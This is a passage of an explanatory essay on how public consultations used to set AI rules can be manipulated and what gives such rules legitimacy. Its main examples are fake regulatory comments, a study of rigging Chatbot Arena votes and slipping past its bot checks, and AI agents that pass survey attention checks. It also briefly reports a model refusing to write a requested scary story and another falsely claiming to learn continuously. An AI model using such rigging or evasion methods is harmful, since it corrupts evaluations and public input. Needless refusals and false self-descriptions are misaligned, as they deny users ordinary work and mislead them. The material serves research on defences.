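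### False identities in open processes

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received a record number of comments, more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

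A group funded by the broadband industry spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million of the fakes, at about 50 cents each. The firms it hired copied names and addresses they already held, and one used details stolen in a data breach. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality, and another 1.6 million came from a source that investigators couldn't identify. The fakes supporting net neutrality had no known budget and outnumbered those from the industry's campaign.

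*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* argues that the reaction to such comments is overwrought and based on a misunderstanding of what the procedure is for. A US agency has to consider the arguments it receives but doesn't have to side with the majority, and a million copies of an argument add nothing to the first. The same applies to an AI developer that reads public comments to find problems it had missed. Fake comments would waste the developer's time, but they would distort the result much more if the developer published percentages or chose rules by counting votes. Even at the FCC, the number of comments was politically useful. According to internal documents that Arbel describes, the industry campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

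Small open surveys attract fake responses too. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care that researchers launched in September 2025 and advertised through clinics, professional bodies and social media. They expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 after four, and they suspected that AI had written most of them. The sudden jump made the problem easy to notice, but thirty fake responses spread over a month might have passed as real.

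### Rigging a chatbot ranking

On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into a public ranking, and developers can advertise a high ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model up. They used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and simulated the dishonest ones to avoid corrupting the live ranking.

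An attacker must first work out which chatbot wrote each answer. The researchers trained a program to do this from the text. In a test on the real site, it recognised between 22 and 30 out of every 30 answers from three models.

Voting only when the favoured model appears is slow, because any one model takes part in about 1% of contests. Min and colleagues cite earlier work in which gaining a single place took over 10,000 votes. But the other contests matter too. The site chooses all the ratings together, so that they fit the whole record of votes as well as possible under this rule:

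P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

If the model ranked just above the favoured one loses to a third model, its rating falls, and the favoured model may overtake it without taking part in that contest.

An attacker with 20,000 dishonest votes, a little over 1% of the total, raised a favoured model by about four places on average when targeting only that model's contests. Voting strategically in every contest raised it by about ten places, and a few hundred votes were enough to change some models' ranks. These results are for an attacker who always knows which model is which. When the attacker did not know the models' identities in half the contests, the gain in one test fell to between four and six places. Another 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

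The simulations do not show whether the live site would have caught the attacker. A small test suggests that at least its bot checks were weak. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a program that sent 100 queries to Chatbot Arena in October 2024 and got past both commercial tools the site used to detect bots.

### Organised real people

A group can brigade an open consultation without using false identities. Suppose a campaign group has 5,000 committed supporters in a country of 50 million adults, and emails them a link to a consultation that attracts 20,000 other people. If all the supporters respond, they make up a fifth of the participants. If the organiser had instead invited 10,000 randomly chosen adults, the invitations would have reached only one supporter on average.

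It is debatable whether such an email counts as manipulation. Charities and trade unions often ask their members to respond to consultations, and the members may sincerely hold the views they submit. The main harm comes when the organiser presents the result as the opinion of the wider public. That claim would be doubtful even without the email, because ordinary volunteers are self-selected too.

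### Survey panels with missing people

Survey companies usually pay their members a small sum per survey, so members can earn more by having software answer for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that could do this. For each survey, he gave the system an invented age, income, education and home state, and it kept track of its earlier answers to stay consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, trick questions survey companies use to catch careless people and simple bots. When asked to do something few people can do, such as write code in FORTRAN, an old programming language, it nearly always declined.

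Westwood also looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. They had 1,599 respondents on average, and between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. A two-point lead among 1,600 people is a lead of 32 people, so 33 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Reversing a 40-point lead would take more than 640. A clear majority for a rule about chatbots is therefore much harder to reverse with fake respondents than a narrow one.

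The risk also depends on how the organiser recruits. Westwood considers river sampling from websites the most exposed. He thinks surveys that recruit through random telephone numbers or addresses are probably immune, since nobody can arrange to receive an invitation. The risk for a quota panel depends largely on how the company chooses members for each survey. If it invites 1,000 of a million members at random, getting 50 fakes into the survey takes about 50,000 fake accounts. If members can pick surveys from a list, 50 fake accounts may be enough.

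Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific track each member's behaviour over time and check devices for signs of coordination. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and one of the reply's authors works for Prolific while another used to advise it. They are still right that Westwood did not test whether his system could join a panel and stay there.

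Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI respondents on seven platforms. They first tried 12 tests on AI systems and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that flagged many of the AI systems but almost none of the people. One checked for inhuman typing patterns, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

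| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate. The samples were small, and some of those who failed may have been real people who pasted in text. The study did not cover YouGov or PureSpectrum, so it can't show how many participants were fake in Meta's forums, Anthropic's Public Record or the panel that wrote a constitution. Meta's forums required a weekend of video discussion, which is much harder to fake than a questionnaire.

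Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that the people who send AI agents to answer surveys want a few dollars and don't care about the results. Evading good tests may cost them more than they earn. An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never detected, though it did not attempt one of the five tests. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Someone who wanted to change the result might be willing to pay that. At the same price, 52 fake respondents would cost $324, plus the cost of getting 52 accounts into the sample.

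Even agents used only to collect survey payments can distort a survey about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On MTurk, the platform with the most failures, removing them lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. A developer that surveyed the unfiltered group would have concluded that the public was more relaxed about AI than it was.

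Real members can also get help from a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons. Only 6% failed tests for AI agents on the same platform, but those tests may miss people who use a chatbot for only part of an answer. This matters most when participants write statements for a constitution. If many of them ask a chatbot what rules chatbots should follow, the public's constitution will partly consist of the chatbot's answers.

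### Lying to win a seat in an assembly

Volunteers for a citizens' assembly can improve their chances of being selected by lying about themselves, because the quotas favour groups that volunteer less often. In the earlier example, 160 graduates compete for 40 seats and 60 non-graduates compete for the other 60, so a graduate has a 25% chance. If she claims not to have a degree, she becomes one of 61 people competing for 60 seats, and her chance rises to 98%.

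If ten graduates falsely say they have no degree, about nine of them get seats meant for non-graduates. The panel then appears to meet its quotas but has about 49 graduates instead of 40. Organisers can check ages and addresses fairly easily against documents. Education is harder to check, and they have almost no way to tell whether someone is really an undecided voter.

The selection method can limit the reward for lying. De Azevedo and Gölz's lottery makes every valid panel equally likely. They prove that, as the pool of volunteers grows, it limits the reward roughly as well as any method can, by a measure that Flanigan and colleagues had proposed earlier. No method could have helped in the example, because every valid panel had to include all 60 non-graduates. But with ten times as many volunteers of each kind, the same lie would raise the graduate's chance only from 2.5% to 10%. Inviting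 more people therefore helps, but costs more.

People can lie about their traits to get onto quota panels too, because members usually report their own traits. A simple random sample without quotas gives nobody this reason to lie.

### What an organiser can tilt

An organiser can influence the result without inventing a single participant, and the outside world may have no way of knowing.

| What the organiser chooses | How this could tilt the result | What an outsider can check |
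|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One company's members may be keener on AI than another's | The company's name, but rarely who is on its panel |
| Screening questions | They can remove people with a particular outlook | The wording, but not what the excluded people would have answered |
| Quotas | Leaving out a trait can hide an imbalance | The list of traits, and the sample's match with the census |
| When to stop | The organiser can wait until a preferred answer is ahead | Whether the sample matches a size announced in advance |
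| Which panel to use | The organiser can repeat a private lottery until it likes the result | Little, unless the draw is public |

All but the last of these checks depend on what the organiser publishes. Huang and colleagues named their supplier and printed their screening questions, so readers can see whom the panel left out. They also released the anonymised votes and their code, and acknowledged that their methods for selecting and merging statements gave them "researcher degrees of freedom". For instance, they had no "true" reference point for the cut-off, and could have set it to match the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution instead of the number of ideas. Readers can use the released data to work out which statements a different cut-off would have let in, but not how the people who failed the screening would have voted.

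Even an honest organiser can get a misleading result by choosing when to stop collecting answers. Suppose the public is evenly split on a rule, and the organiser checks the results after every 100 answers, up to 1,000. A single check would show a statistically significant majority for one side about 5% of the time, but at least one of the ten checks would do so about 19% of the time. An organiser who stops at that point would report a majority that doesn't exist, even though every answer is genuine. The organiser can avoid suspicion by announcing the sample size before collecting answers.

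Public lotteries address the risk of a rigged or repeated draw. The organiser could, for example, publish a numbered list of 1,000 valid panels, with a code in place of each volunteer's name, and draw a number in front of witnesses. A volunteer who appears on 250 of the panels can see that she has a 25% chance of being selected. De Azevedo and Gölz show how to run their methods as physical lotteries of this kind.

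A public draw is weak evidence of fairness if the organiser chose the list of panels to suit itself. The older software doesn't rule this out, but de Azevedo and Gölz's quotas-only method has one correct lottery for each pool and set of quotas, so the organiser has no choice to make at that stage. The method is also highly random, which makes it harder to predict whom to bribe. But nobody can tell from the lottery whether the organiser sent out the invitations fairly or left somebody out of the pool.

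### How few votes can change a rule

An average statement in Collective Constitutional AI received about 139 votes. Suppose those votes came from two equal opinion groups of about 70 voters each, with estimated agreement of 90% in the first and 85% in the second. The statement's group-aware consensus score would be the product of the two, 0.765, which is above the 0.723 needed to enter the constitution.

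Now five more people in the second group vote "disagree". The estimate adds 1 to a group's agreements and 2 to its votes, so the second group's 85% corresponds to 61.2 out of 72. The new votes increase only the second number:

before: 0.90 × 61.2/72 = 0.765

after: 0.90 × 61.2/77 = 0.715

The statement falls below the cut-off. Four extra votes would have left it just above, at 0.725. The statement only has to lose its place among the most popular ones, whereas turning an 85% majority into a minority would take about 50 votes in that group alone.

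Adding support takes more votes than removing it. A statement with 90% agreement in the first group and 75% in the second scores 0.675, about as far below the cut-off as the first statement was above it. It would need 20 extra "agree" votes in the second group to enter the constitution.

The example assumes that Polis would place all five newcomers in the second group, which depends on how they vote on everything else, and that the groups would otherwise stay the same. It also holds the cut-off fixed, but Huang and colleagues set it by counting down to 95 ideas, so removing one statement could let in another. The same idea might also survive in a similar statement. An ordinary participant voted on only about 14% of the statements, so getting five votes on a particular statement would take about 36 ordinary participants or five very persistent ones. However, the smaller group in the real exercise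 supplied only about 50 votes on a typical statement, and at that number four extra votes would be enough.

The score falls by only 0.05, about half the margin of uncertainty that scores near the cut-off already had, so nobody could spot the interference from the score alone. Since so few votes can matter, an organiser has to rely mainly on making it hard to join, especially more than once. To cast those five votes in Collective Constitutional AI, an attacker needed places on a commercial survey panel and answers that passed the screening, whereas an open Polis conversation without identity checks would require only the link.

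### What each defence costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) judges defences by how much they add to an attacker's bill:

total cost = (N/m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per vote + cost of recognising the models

An attacker who needs N votes and casts m from each account needs N/m accounts. If accounts cost $1 each, an attacker who needs 20,000 votes and casts 100 from each account would spend $200 on accounts. Limiting each account to ten votes would raise this to $2,000.

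Vote limits help much less in a Polis conversation, where each account already has only one vote per statement, and they can even make manipulation easier. If each of the 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI had voted only ten times, the average statement would have received 36 votes instead of 139, and fewer dishonest votes would have been enough to defeat it.

Single-use invitation codes make it harder for an attacker to get extra accounts. The organiser can post one code to each randomly chosen address, so an attacker has to find people willing to sell or give away theirs. But people without a code can't take part, so the process is no longer open. If anyone can request a code, the codes offer little protection unless the organiser also checks who requests them.

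Identity checks are the most direct defence against Sybil attacks, because an attacker needs a separate set of documents for each entry. But they exclude people without documents and add a cost per participant. Some people may also be less frank about sexual content or politics if the organiser has a copy of their passport. A personhood check aims to avoid this by confirming that each account belongs to a different person without recording who they are. Ordinary bot checks are weaker, because the same person can pass them repeatedly.

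Neither kind of check stops organised real people, so the campaign group's 5,000 supporters would all pass. A verified member can also let a chatbot write the answers. Prolific advertises its participants as ID-checked, but their high rate of copying and pasting suggests that some do this.

Organisers can also look for suspicious behaviour afterwards. Min and colleagues tested three methods on the chatbot ranking. Suspending accounts that repeated the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. The second method compared each user's votes with those of normal users. It worked until the attacker cast about a fifth of its votes normally. The detection rate then fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of its gain. The third method discarded votes for a model that was very likely to lose. In its strictest form, it reduced the gain from the better attacks from about ten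 places to six or seven.

The third method also discards honest votes, because weaker models sometimes give the better answer. In a consultation about values, filtering out unlikely votes would exclude people with unusual opinions, whom the organiser may particularly want to hear from. Tests for AI respondents also wrongly flagged 2.4% of real people when used in person. At the same rate, about 1,900 of 80,000 honest participants would lose their say.

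If a campaign's supporters all vote alike and end up in one opinion group, scoring by agreement across groups prevents them from putting a statement into the constitution without support from the other groups, however many supporters join. But it also makes blocking easier, since a campaign that forms even a small opinion group of its own can keep out any statement it dislikes.

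## Who decides what is asked

An organiser can keep out every false identity and still tilt the result of a consultation on AI values by controlling the agenda. It can do this when it chooses the topic, for example by asking how a chatbot should behave but not whether the company should release it. It can also do this when it writes the options, or the opening statements that participants vote on, when it removes contributions it considers unsuitable, and when it turns the remaining answers into rules.

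Gelauff explains that the convener of a Polis conversation also decides the order in which statements appear, who hears about the conversation and when reminders go out. *Living constitutions* (2026) points out that whoever designs such a procedure makes choices about values before anyone takes part, and that those choices may not have been democratically authorised.

Participants in AI projects rarely help choose the topic. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites a review of 80 projects that involved people in designing AI. Only ten let participants help set the system's scope and purpose, and only three involved them throughout. In the other 70, participants might have helped improve a hiring tool, for example, but could not have said that the employer shouldn't use one.

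### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The invitation to the Collective Constitutional AI panel read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. This limited participants to proposing rules for the chatbot, not for the company that made it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the process didn't cover organisational or governance decisions and could distract people from them.

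The first participants needed something to vote on, so the researchers wrote 21 opening statements, called seed statements. They based seven of these on Anthropic's constitution and tried to cover a range of views with the rest. The seeds included one that the AI should protect free speech even when confronted with offensive content, and another that it should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed statements that were out of scope.

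Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made much difference, because there were eventually 275 statements and only the earliest voters were more likely to see the seeds. The average participant voted on about 38 statements, of which about three would have been seeds if the software had drawn evenly from all 275. The argument wouldn't apply to a Polis conversation set to show seeds first, an option Gelauff lists.

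The earliest voters may have had a disproportionate influence. Participants could add a statement only after voting on 30, or on everything available if there were fewer. The first participants therefore had to vote on all 21 seeds, the only statements available at the start, before writing their own. Their statements then became examples for later participants. The seeds were included because of confusion in the pilots, which also suggests that seeds affect what people write.

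Another test of the claim is how well the seeds did in the vote. Nine of the 21, or 43%, reappear in the public's constitution with little change. A rough count from the researchers' published lists suggests that about 110 of the 275 statements, or 40%, contributed to it, so the seeds had no obvious advantage overall. Five of the seven seeds based on Anthropic's constitution got in, but seven is a small sample. If each had a 40% chance of getting in, five or more would do so about one time in ten.

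Participants also rejected many of the researchers' seeds. None of the eight that the researchers had marked as potentially controversial was included, although a differently worded principle against spreading conspiracy theories was.

The rule "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" appears word for word in both Anthropic's constitution and the public one. The researchers turned Anthropic's rule into a seed, participants approved it, and the researchers then turned it back into an instruction. Cases like this explain only a little of the overlap between the two constitutions. About half of the public's ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution, but only five of the public constitution's 75 principles came from Anthropic's rules through seeds.

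The seeds therefore probably influenced the kind of statement people wrote more than they influenced which statements won. The researchers would have to rerun the process with different seeds to measure this influence.

Moderation had a more visible effect. Huang and colleagues decided in advance to remove statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. The statements they considered irrelevant included "The AI should report illegal activity" and "The AI should be up to date with all current events". Changing a constitution couldn't give the chatbot either ability.

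That was a reasonable technical judgement about a chatbot in 2023, though the objection is weaker for an AI agent that can send emails. But whether an AI should report its users to the police is also a question about values. Participants might have disagreed strongly about it, but none of them could vote on that statement.

The line was also hard to draw consistently. The final constitution includes a preference for the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", although the model could not learn from its conversations either. When the researchers asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and that it was learning continuously. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training.

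The researchers then had to decide how many statements to keep. They matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution partly because they had not changed the training method and worried that it might fail on a document of a very different length. This cut-off meant that a statement just below it had no influence on training. They could instead have kept every statement and given the most popular ones more influence.

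Merging similar statements reduced the weight of ideas that many people had suggested. By the same rough count, the researchers turned about 70 statements into 34 principles. Thirteen statements about honesty and accuracy, for example, became eight principles. Huang and colleagues reasoned that people might have submitted the same idea only because they hadn't seen each other's statements. They left the repetition in Anthropic's constitution, where the word "harmless" appears six times.

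Merging statements sometimes changed their meaning too. One participant wanted balanced information that reflected "both sides of the political spectrum", which became "all sides of a situation" in the merged version. Another wrote that AI "should only be used as a tool for good", a demand on the people who use it. The researchers merged this into a principle favouring the response "most oriented towards the good", because a constitution of this kind can instruct only the model.

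Even a light rewording could have odd results. One principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary", though whoever suggested it may not have had scary stories in mind. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the other model wrote one.

The scoring method also kept some disagreements out of the constitution. Two seed statements took opposite sides on whether the AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, and both were excluded because the opinion groups disagreed about them. Huang and colleagues note that they left the model to weigh conflicting principles. Selecting statements by consensus therefore gives a developer little help with the questions that divide people.

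### OpenAI's prepared answers

For its 2025 exercise, OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal behaviour might be subjective. It generated three answers to each prompt, meant to cover different realistic opinions, and added a fourth from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked and commented on these answers, but OpenAI did not ask them to comment on the Model Spec itself.

A participant who disliked all four answers could say so in her explanation, but her ranking would show only which one she disliked least. She had no way to add a situation she thought OpenAI should have asked about. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback.

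The choice of prompts can change the overall agreement rate. Suppose participants agree with the Model Spec's ranking 90% of the time on honesty and 60% of the time on sexual content. If there are twice as many prompts about honesty as about sexual content, overall agreement is 80%. With equal numbers, it is 75%, even though participants' views are the same. The 80% agreement that OpenAI reported therefore depends partly on its mix of prompts.

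Participants also judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. For example, they could rank answers to a request for erotica without considering children's safety. OpenAI considered such wider risks during its internal review, along with its safety policy and product changes already under way. Participants had no part in that review, so they couldn't say how they would balance those risks against their own preferences.

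The company tried two methods of turning the rankings into proposed rules. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements between participants and the Model Spec and proposed amendments. The system kept the amendments that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed amendments, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

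The two methods could produce different rules from the same answers. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The Model Spec also ranks its instructions by authority, and OpenAI says that amendments to higher-ranked instructions were less likely to succeed.

### The forums' 38 proposals

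Chang and colleagues report that the agenda of Meta's October 2023 forum consisted of 38 policy proposals, presented with background material and arguments on each side. Participants can't have written the proposals, because they rated them in a survey before the first discussion. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material and provided many of the experts.

Meta says it develops the educational material with Stanford and other outside experts. It considers a topic suitable if it may matter to society, involves difficult trade-offs or varied opinions, and affects more than one product. The last condition makes it hard for a forum to address a complaint about one Meta product.

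The choice of proposals matters because a small change to one can alter its support considerably. Three of the proposals said that chatbots should use people's past conversations to offer "the best user experience", but under different conditions. The control group gave them these average ratings in the first survey:

| Condition | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 5.75 | 4.43 | 5.07 | 5.14 |
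| If the user is informed | 7.57 | 6.85 | 7.22 | 7.18 |
| If the user is informed and can access and delete the history | 7.75 | 7.49 | 7.33 | 7.49 |

Adding the condition that the user is informed raised the rating by about 2 points in every country, while the largest estimated effect of deliberation on any proposal in any country was 1.15 points. People had good reason to rate the policies differently, but if the forum had offered only one of the three, readers could have formed a very different impression of how the public feels about chatbots that remember conversations.

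All three also describe the purpose as improving the user's experience. Companies might want the same data for other reasons, such as advertising, which is Meta's main source of income. Chang and colleagues list 36 proposals in their comparison of participants and controls, and none mentions advertising.

Near the end of each discussion, the small groups agreed on questions for the experts, which let participants raise subjects that the briefing had neglected. When the organisers asked what message they wanted to send to technology companies, participants stressed privacy, data security and openness about how companies use data. But they could not add new proposals for everyone to rate, because the final survey measured changes in ratings of the original ones.

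The later industry-wide forum had a similar starting point. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the forum's subject as difficult trade-offs in technology policy and product development. According to Meta, the guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will offer agents, so someone who thought it was too early to release them would have had to raise that objection in an answer about use.

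The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says the outside reviewers who vetted the material for balance and accuracy included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a US digital rights group), and academics from two Indian institutions. This should make a one-sided briefing less likely, but it doesn't let participants change the list of questions.

A selected sample can also discuss an agenda that a company didn't set. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 national poll took its proposals from a Colorado law, so state legislators had written them. The poll left out generative AI because the law did.

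### Free answers and open agendas

Anthropic's interviews were open to far more people than any of these samples, but everyone got the same main questions, which they could answer however they liked. One interviewee in Germany said that AI should be cleaning windows and emptying the dishwasher so that people could paint and write poetry, but that it was currently the other way round. The interviewee could not choose how this answer was categorized. Anthropic published it as an example of AI failing to deliver what people wanted, but it could equally be a comment on which jobs companies choose to automate.

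vTaiwan gives participants more control. People can raise topics at its open meetings, and once a consultation begins they can write statements for others to vote on. The government still has a good deal of influence, because a topic is unlikely to lead to a new law unless a ministry takes it up.

Outside AI, the German-speaking region of East Belgium lets a permanent citizens' council choose the topics for new citizens' assemblies. The region's parliament created the council in 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months and are chosen by lottery from people who have already taken part in an assembly.

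The regional parliament, the regional government and any group of 100 residents can suggest topics to the council, which chooses among them. Its first choice was care for people who need nursing. It can choose only subjects within the region's powers, so it could ask an assembly about schools but not about Belgium's army. The council's 24 members are far too few to measure public opinion accurately, but choosing a worthwhile question requires less precision than estimating how many people support an answer.

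| Process | Who chose the topic | What participants could add | Who turned answers into a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Statements for others to vote on | Researchers selected, merged and reworded statements |
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | OpenAI | Explanations and criteria that other participants didn't see | Researchers and a model drafted amendments for internal review |
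| Meta's 2023 forum | Meta | Questions for the experts | Stanford reported the survey ratings |
| Anthropic's interviews | Anthropic | Any answer to the set questions | Claude sorted answers into categories |
| vTaiwan | Participants or the government | Topics and statements | Participants discussed proposals, which ministries could take up |
| East Belgium | A council chosen by lot | Topics, with 100 residents' support | An assembly wrote recommendations for parliament |

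### Does a closed sample strengthen the organiser's control?

Someone has to settle the question before participants arrive, whether they are selected or sign up themselves. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a deliberative process as taking a remit and a population as inputs and producing a decision, and Anthropic's open interviews also had fixed questions. Setting the question in advance therefore can't be enough to show that closed samples are worse, or that selecting participants makes the organiser's control over the agenda harder to challenge.

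The argument also depends on the claim that outsiders can't correct the organiser's omissions. In an open process, people who think the organiser has left out something important can join and say so. With a closed sample, they have to hope that somebody in it has the same thought, and even 1,000 people drawn at random may include nobody from a very small group. This is an advantage of open sign-up only where participants can add statements or topics.

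Another premise is that selected participants depend on the organiser for information. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers this the major weakness of citizens' assemblies, because sponsors and organising committees choose the experts, set the priorities and control the pace. It adds that assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the issues they are given, and tend to treat them almost as mathematical problems. This is probably the strongest part of the argument, though a comparison with open consultations would strengthen it further, since they may redefine their questions just as rarely.

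People who arrive alone may find it hard to resist the organiser's agenda. A trade union that objects to a consultation's questions can say so publicly and tell its members to stay away, but if a panel member leaves in protest, the organiser may simply call an alternate. However, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* finds that assembly members form bonds and come to see themselves as a group with a common purpose. Such a group could challenge its brief. The people who answered OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed exercises online had no such chance, because they didn't deliberate with each other.

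These premises make a good case against closed samples whose members never meet and can't add anything for others to consider, as in OpenAI's exercise. They are less persuasive against Collective Constitutional AI, which accepted new statements, and they don't apply to East Belgium, where people chosen by lot select the topics.

The usual objection to an open agenda is that whoever is best organised will control it. Suppose 25,000 people join a consultation, each can vote for one proposed topic, and the ten topics with the most votes go forward. Twenty thousand participants spread their votes over 400 topics, which get 50 votes each on average. The other 5,000 belong to a campaign that tells them to divide their votes evenly among ten topics of its own, so each of these gets 500. Unless one of the other topics gets more than 500 votes, a fifth of the participants have chosen the entire agenda.

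The campaign wins here because the other 80% haven't coordinated. A yes-or-no vote would be harder to win, because they could outvote it. People with a serious problem but no organisation, such as freelance translators who have lost work to AI, might never get their concerns into the top ten.

This reply depends on the organiser choosing the topics with the most votes. If the organiser instead gave each group of like-minded participants a share of the agenda proportional to its size, the campaign would get about two places out of ten. Organised groups can also be useful, because they may raise subjects that a company would rather avoid. A digital rights group might well have proposed that Meta's forum include a question about advertising.

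East Belgium's rules limit how far organised groups and the parliament can control the agenda. An organised group can easily collect the 100 signatures needed to put a topic before the council, but collecting 10,000 gives it no more votes there. The parliament can also suggest a topic, but it can't make the council choose it. Both can still try to persuade the council's 24 members, who may also rely on officials for advice about what the region has the power to change.

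## Which design gives AI rules more legitimacy

The 24 members of East Belgium's council can resist both pressure groups and the parliament, but everyone else in the region has to accept the topics they choose. AI rules raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because nearly all the people they affect will have no part in writing them, no matter how a developer recruits participants.

Researchers can use surveys and experiments to study whether these people accept the rules, which is a factual question, but whether they have good reason to accept them is a moral one. The answers can differ, since a company could win wide acceptance for its rules through advertising, and a scrupulously fair panel would win none if nobody had heard of it.

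### Why the public should have a say at all

A developer could leave the rules to moral philosophers and other experts, which Steingrüber and Baum call an epistocratic approach. If the experts could prove that a rule was right, the proof would justify imposing it. But reasonable people disagree about what is right, about how to weigh moral reasons against the law or ordinary politeness, and even about whether there is a single right answer. Supporters of a democratic process hope to justify the rules politically instead, by giving people a say in them and therefore a reason to accept them.

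Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion, because a company that trains a chatbot on certain values may be forcing those values on its users. The argument works only if training a chatbot can coerce people, this coercion would otherwise be illegitimate, and a democratic process can justify it but experts can't. Coercion is doubtful if users can quickly switch to a competitor, though more plausible if their employer allows only one chatbot. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input, along with safeguards against monopolies.

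Another argument is that a large public makes better decisions. It usually relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to choose correctly, a majority becomes more reliable as more people vote. For example, if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 80,001 is right almost always.

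Condorcet's jury theorem favors open sign-up, which can attract far more people, only if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter has only a 49% chance of being right, a large enough crowd is almost always wrong. Voters who follow a campaign's instructions aren't independent. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which fits badly with a case for democracy that began with doubt about correct answers. Experts could use the theorem too, by voting among themselves.

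### The argument for a sample

The argument for sampling starts from the claim that AI rules should be accountable to the people they affect. Volunteers tend to differ from those people. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat and produces a small group that resembles the whole population. Its members therefore have a better claim to speak for everyone than volunteers do.

Few would dispute the opening claim, but it is hard to apply. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, points out that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a chatbot used in dozens of countries. A panel of 1,002 US adults would improve on that for Americans, but it would give a user in Kenya no more reason to accept the result. The chatbot can also affect people who don't use it, such as a job applicant whose letter it reads.

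Only a real lottery gives everybody on the list an equal chance of an invitation, so the claim about equal chances doesn't apply to the panel that wrote a public constitution for Anthropic, to Meta's forums or to OpenAI's study. Even in a real lottery, most people who are invited decline. Someone who declines out of boredom has little reason to complain. A single parent who works nights has a better complaint, although organisers can reduce it by paying for childcare and lost wages.

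Meeting demographic quotas doesn't guarantee that a panel thinks like the public. Revel and Pénigaud quote James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the Deliberative Polling used in Meta's forums, as wanting the group to be "as representative as possible in both demographics and attitudes". An organiser can check attitudes only by also surveying people who declined to take part.

These problems weaken the argument for most existing panels, but better recruitment could reduce them. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont raises an objection that would apply even to a perfect sample.

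### Why defer to a panel of strangers?

Suppose a randomly chosen panel of 100 people spends a weekend discussing whether chatbots should remember past conversations, and supports the idea by 65 to 35. A woman who wasn't on the panel opposes it. The organiser tells her she should accept the panel's conclusion because the panel resembled the public.

Lafont objects that a citizen who wasn't on the panel has no reason to accept its result. The panel contained people like her on both sides, so she can't tell whether she would have joined the majority of 65 or the minority of 35. The panellists heard evidence and arguments that she didn't, and she can't learn their reasons from the final count. If the result binds her anyway, she has to defer blindly to strangers whom she didn't choose and can't remove.

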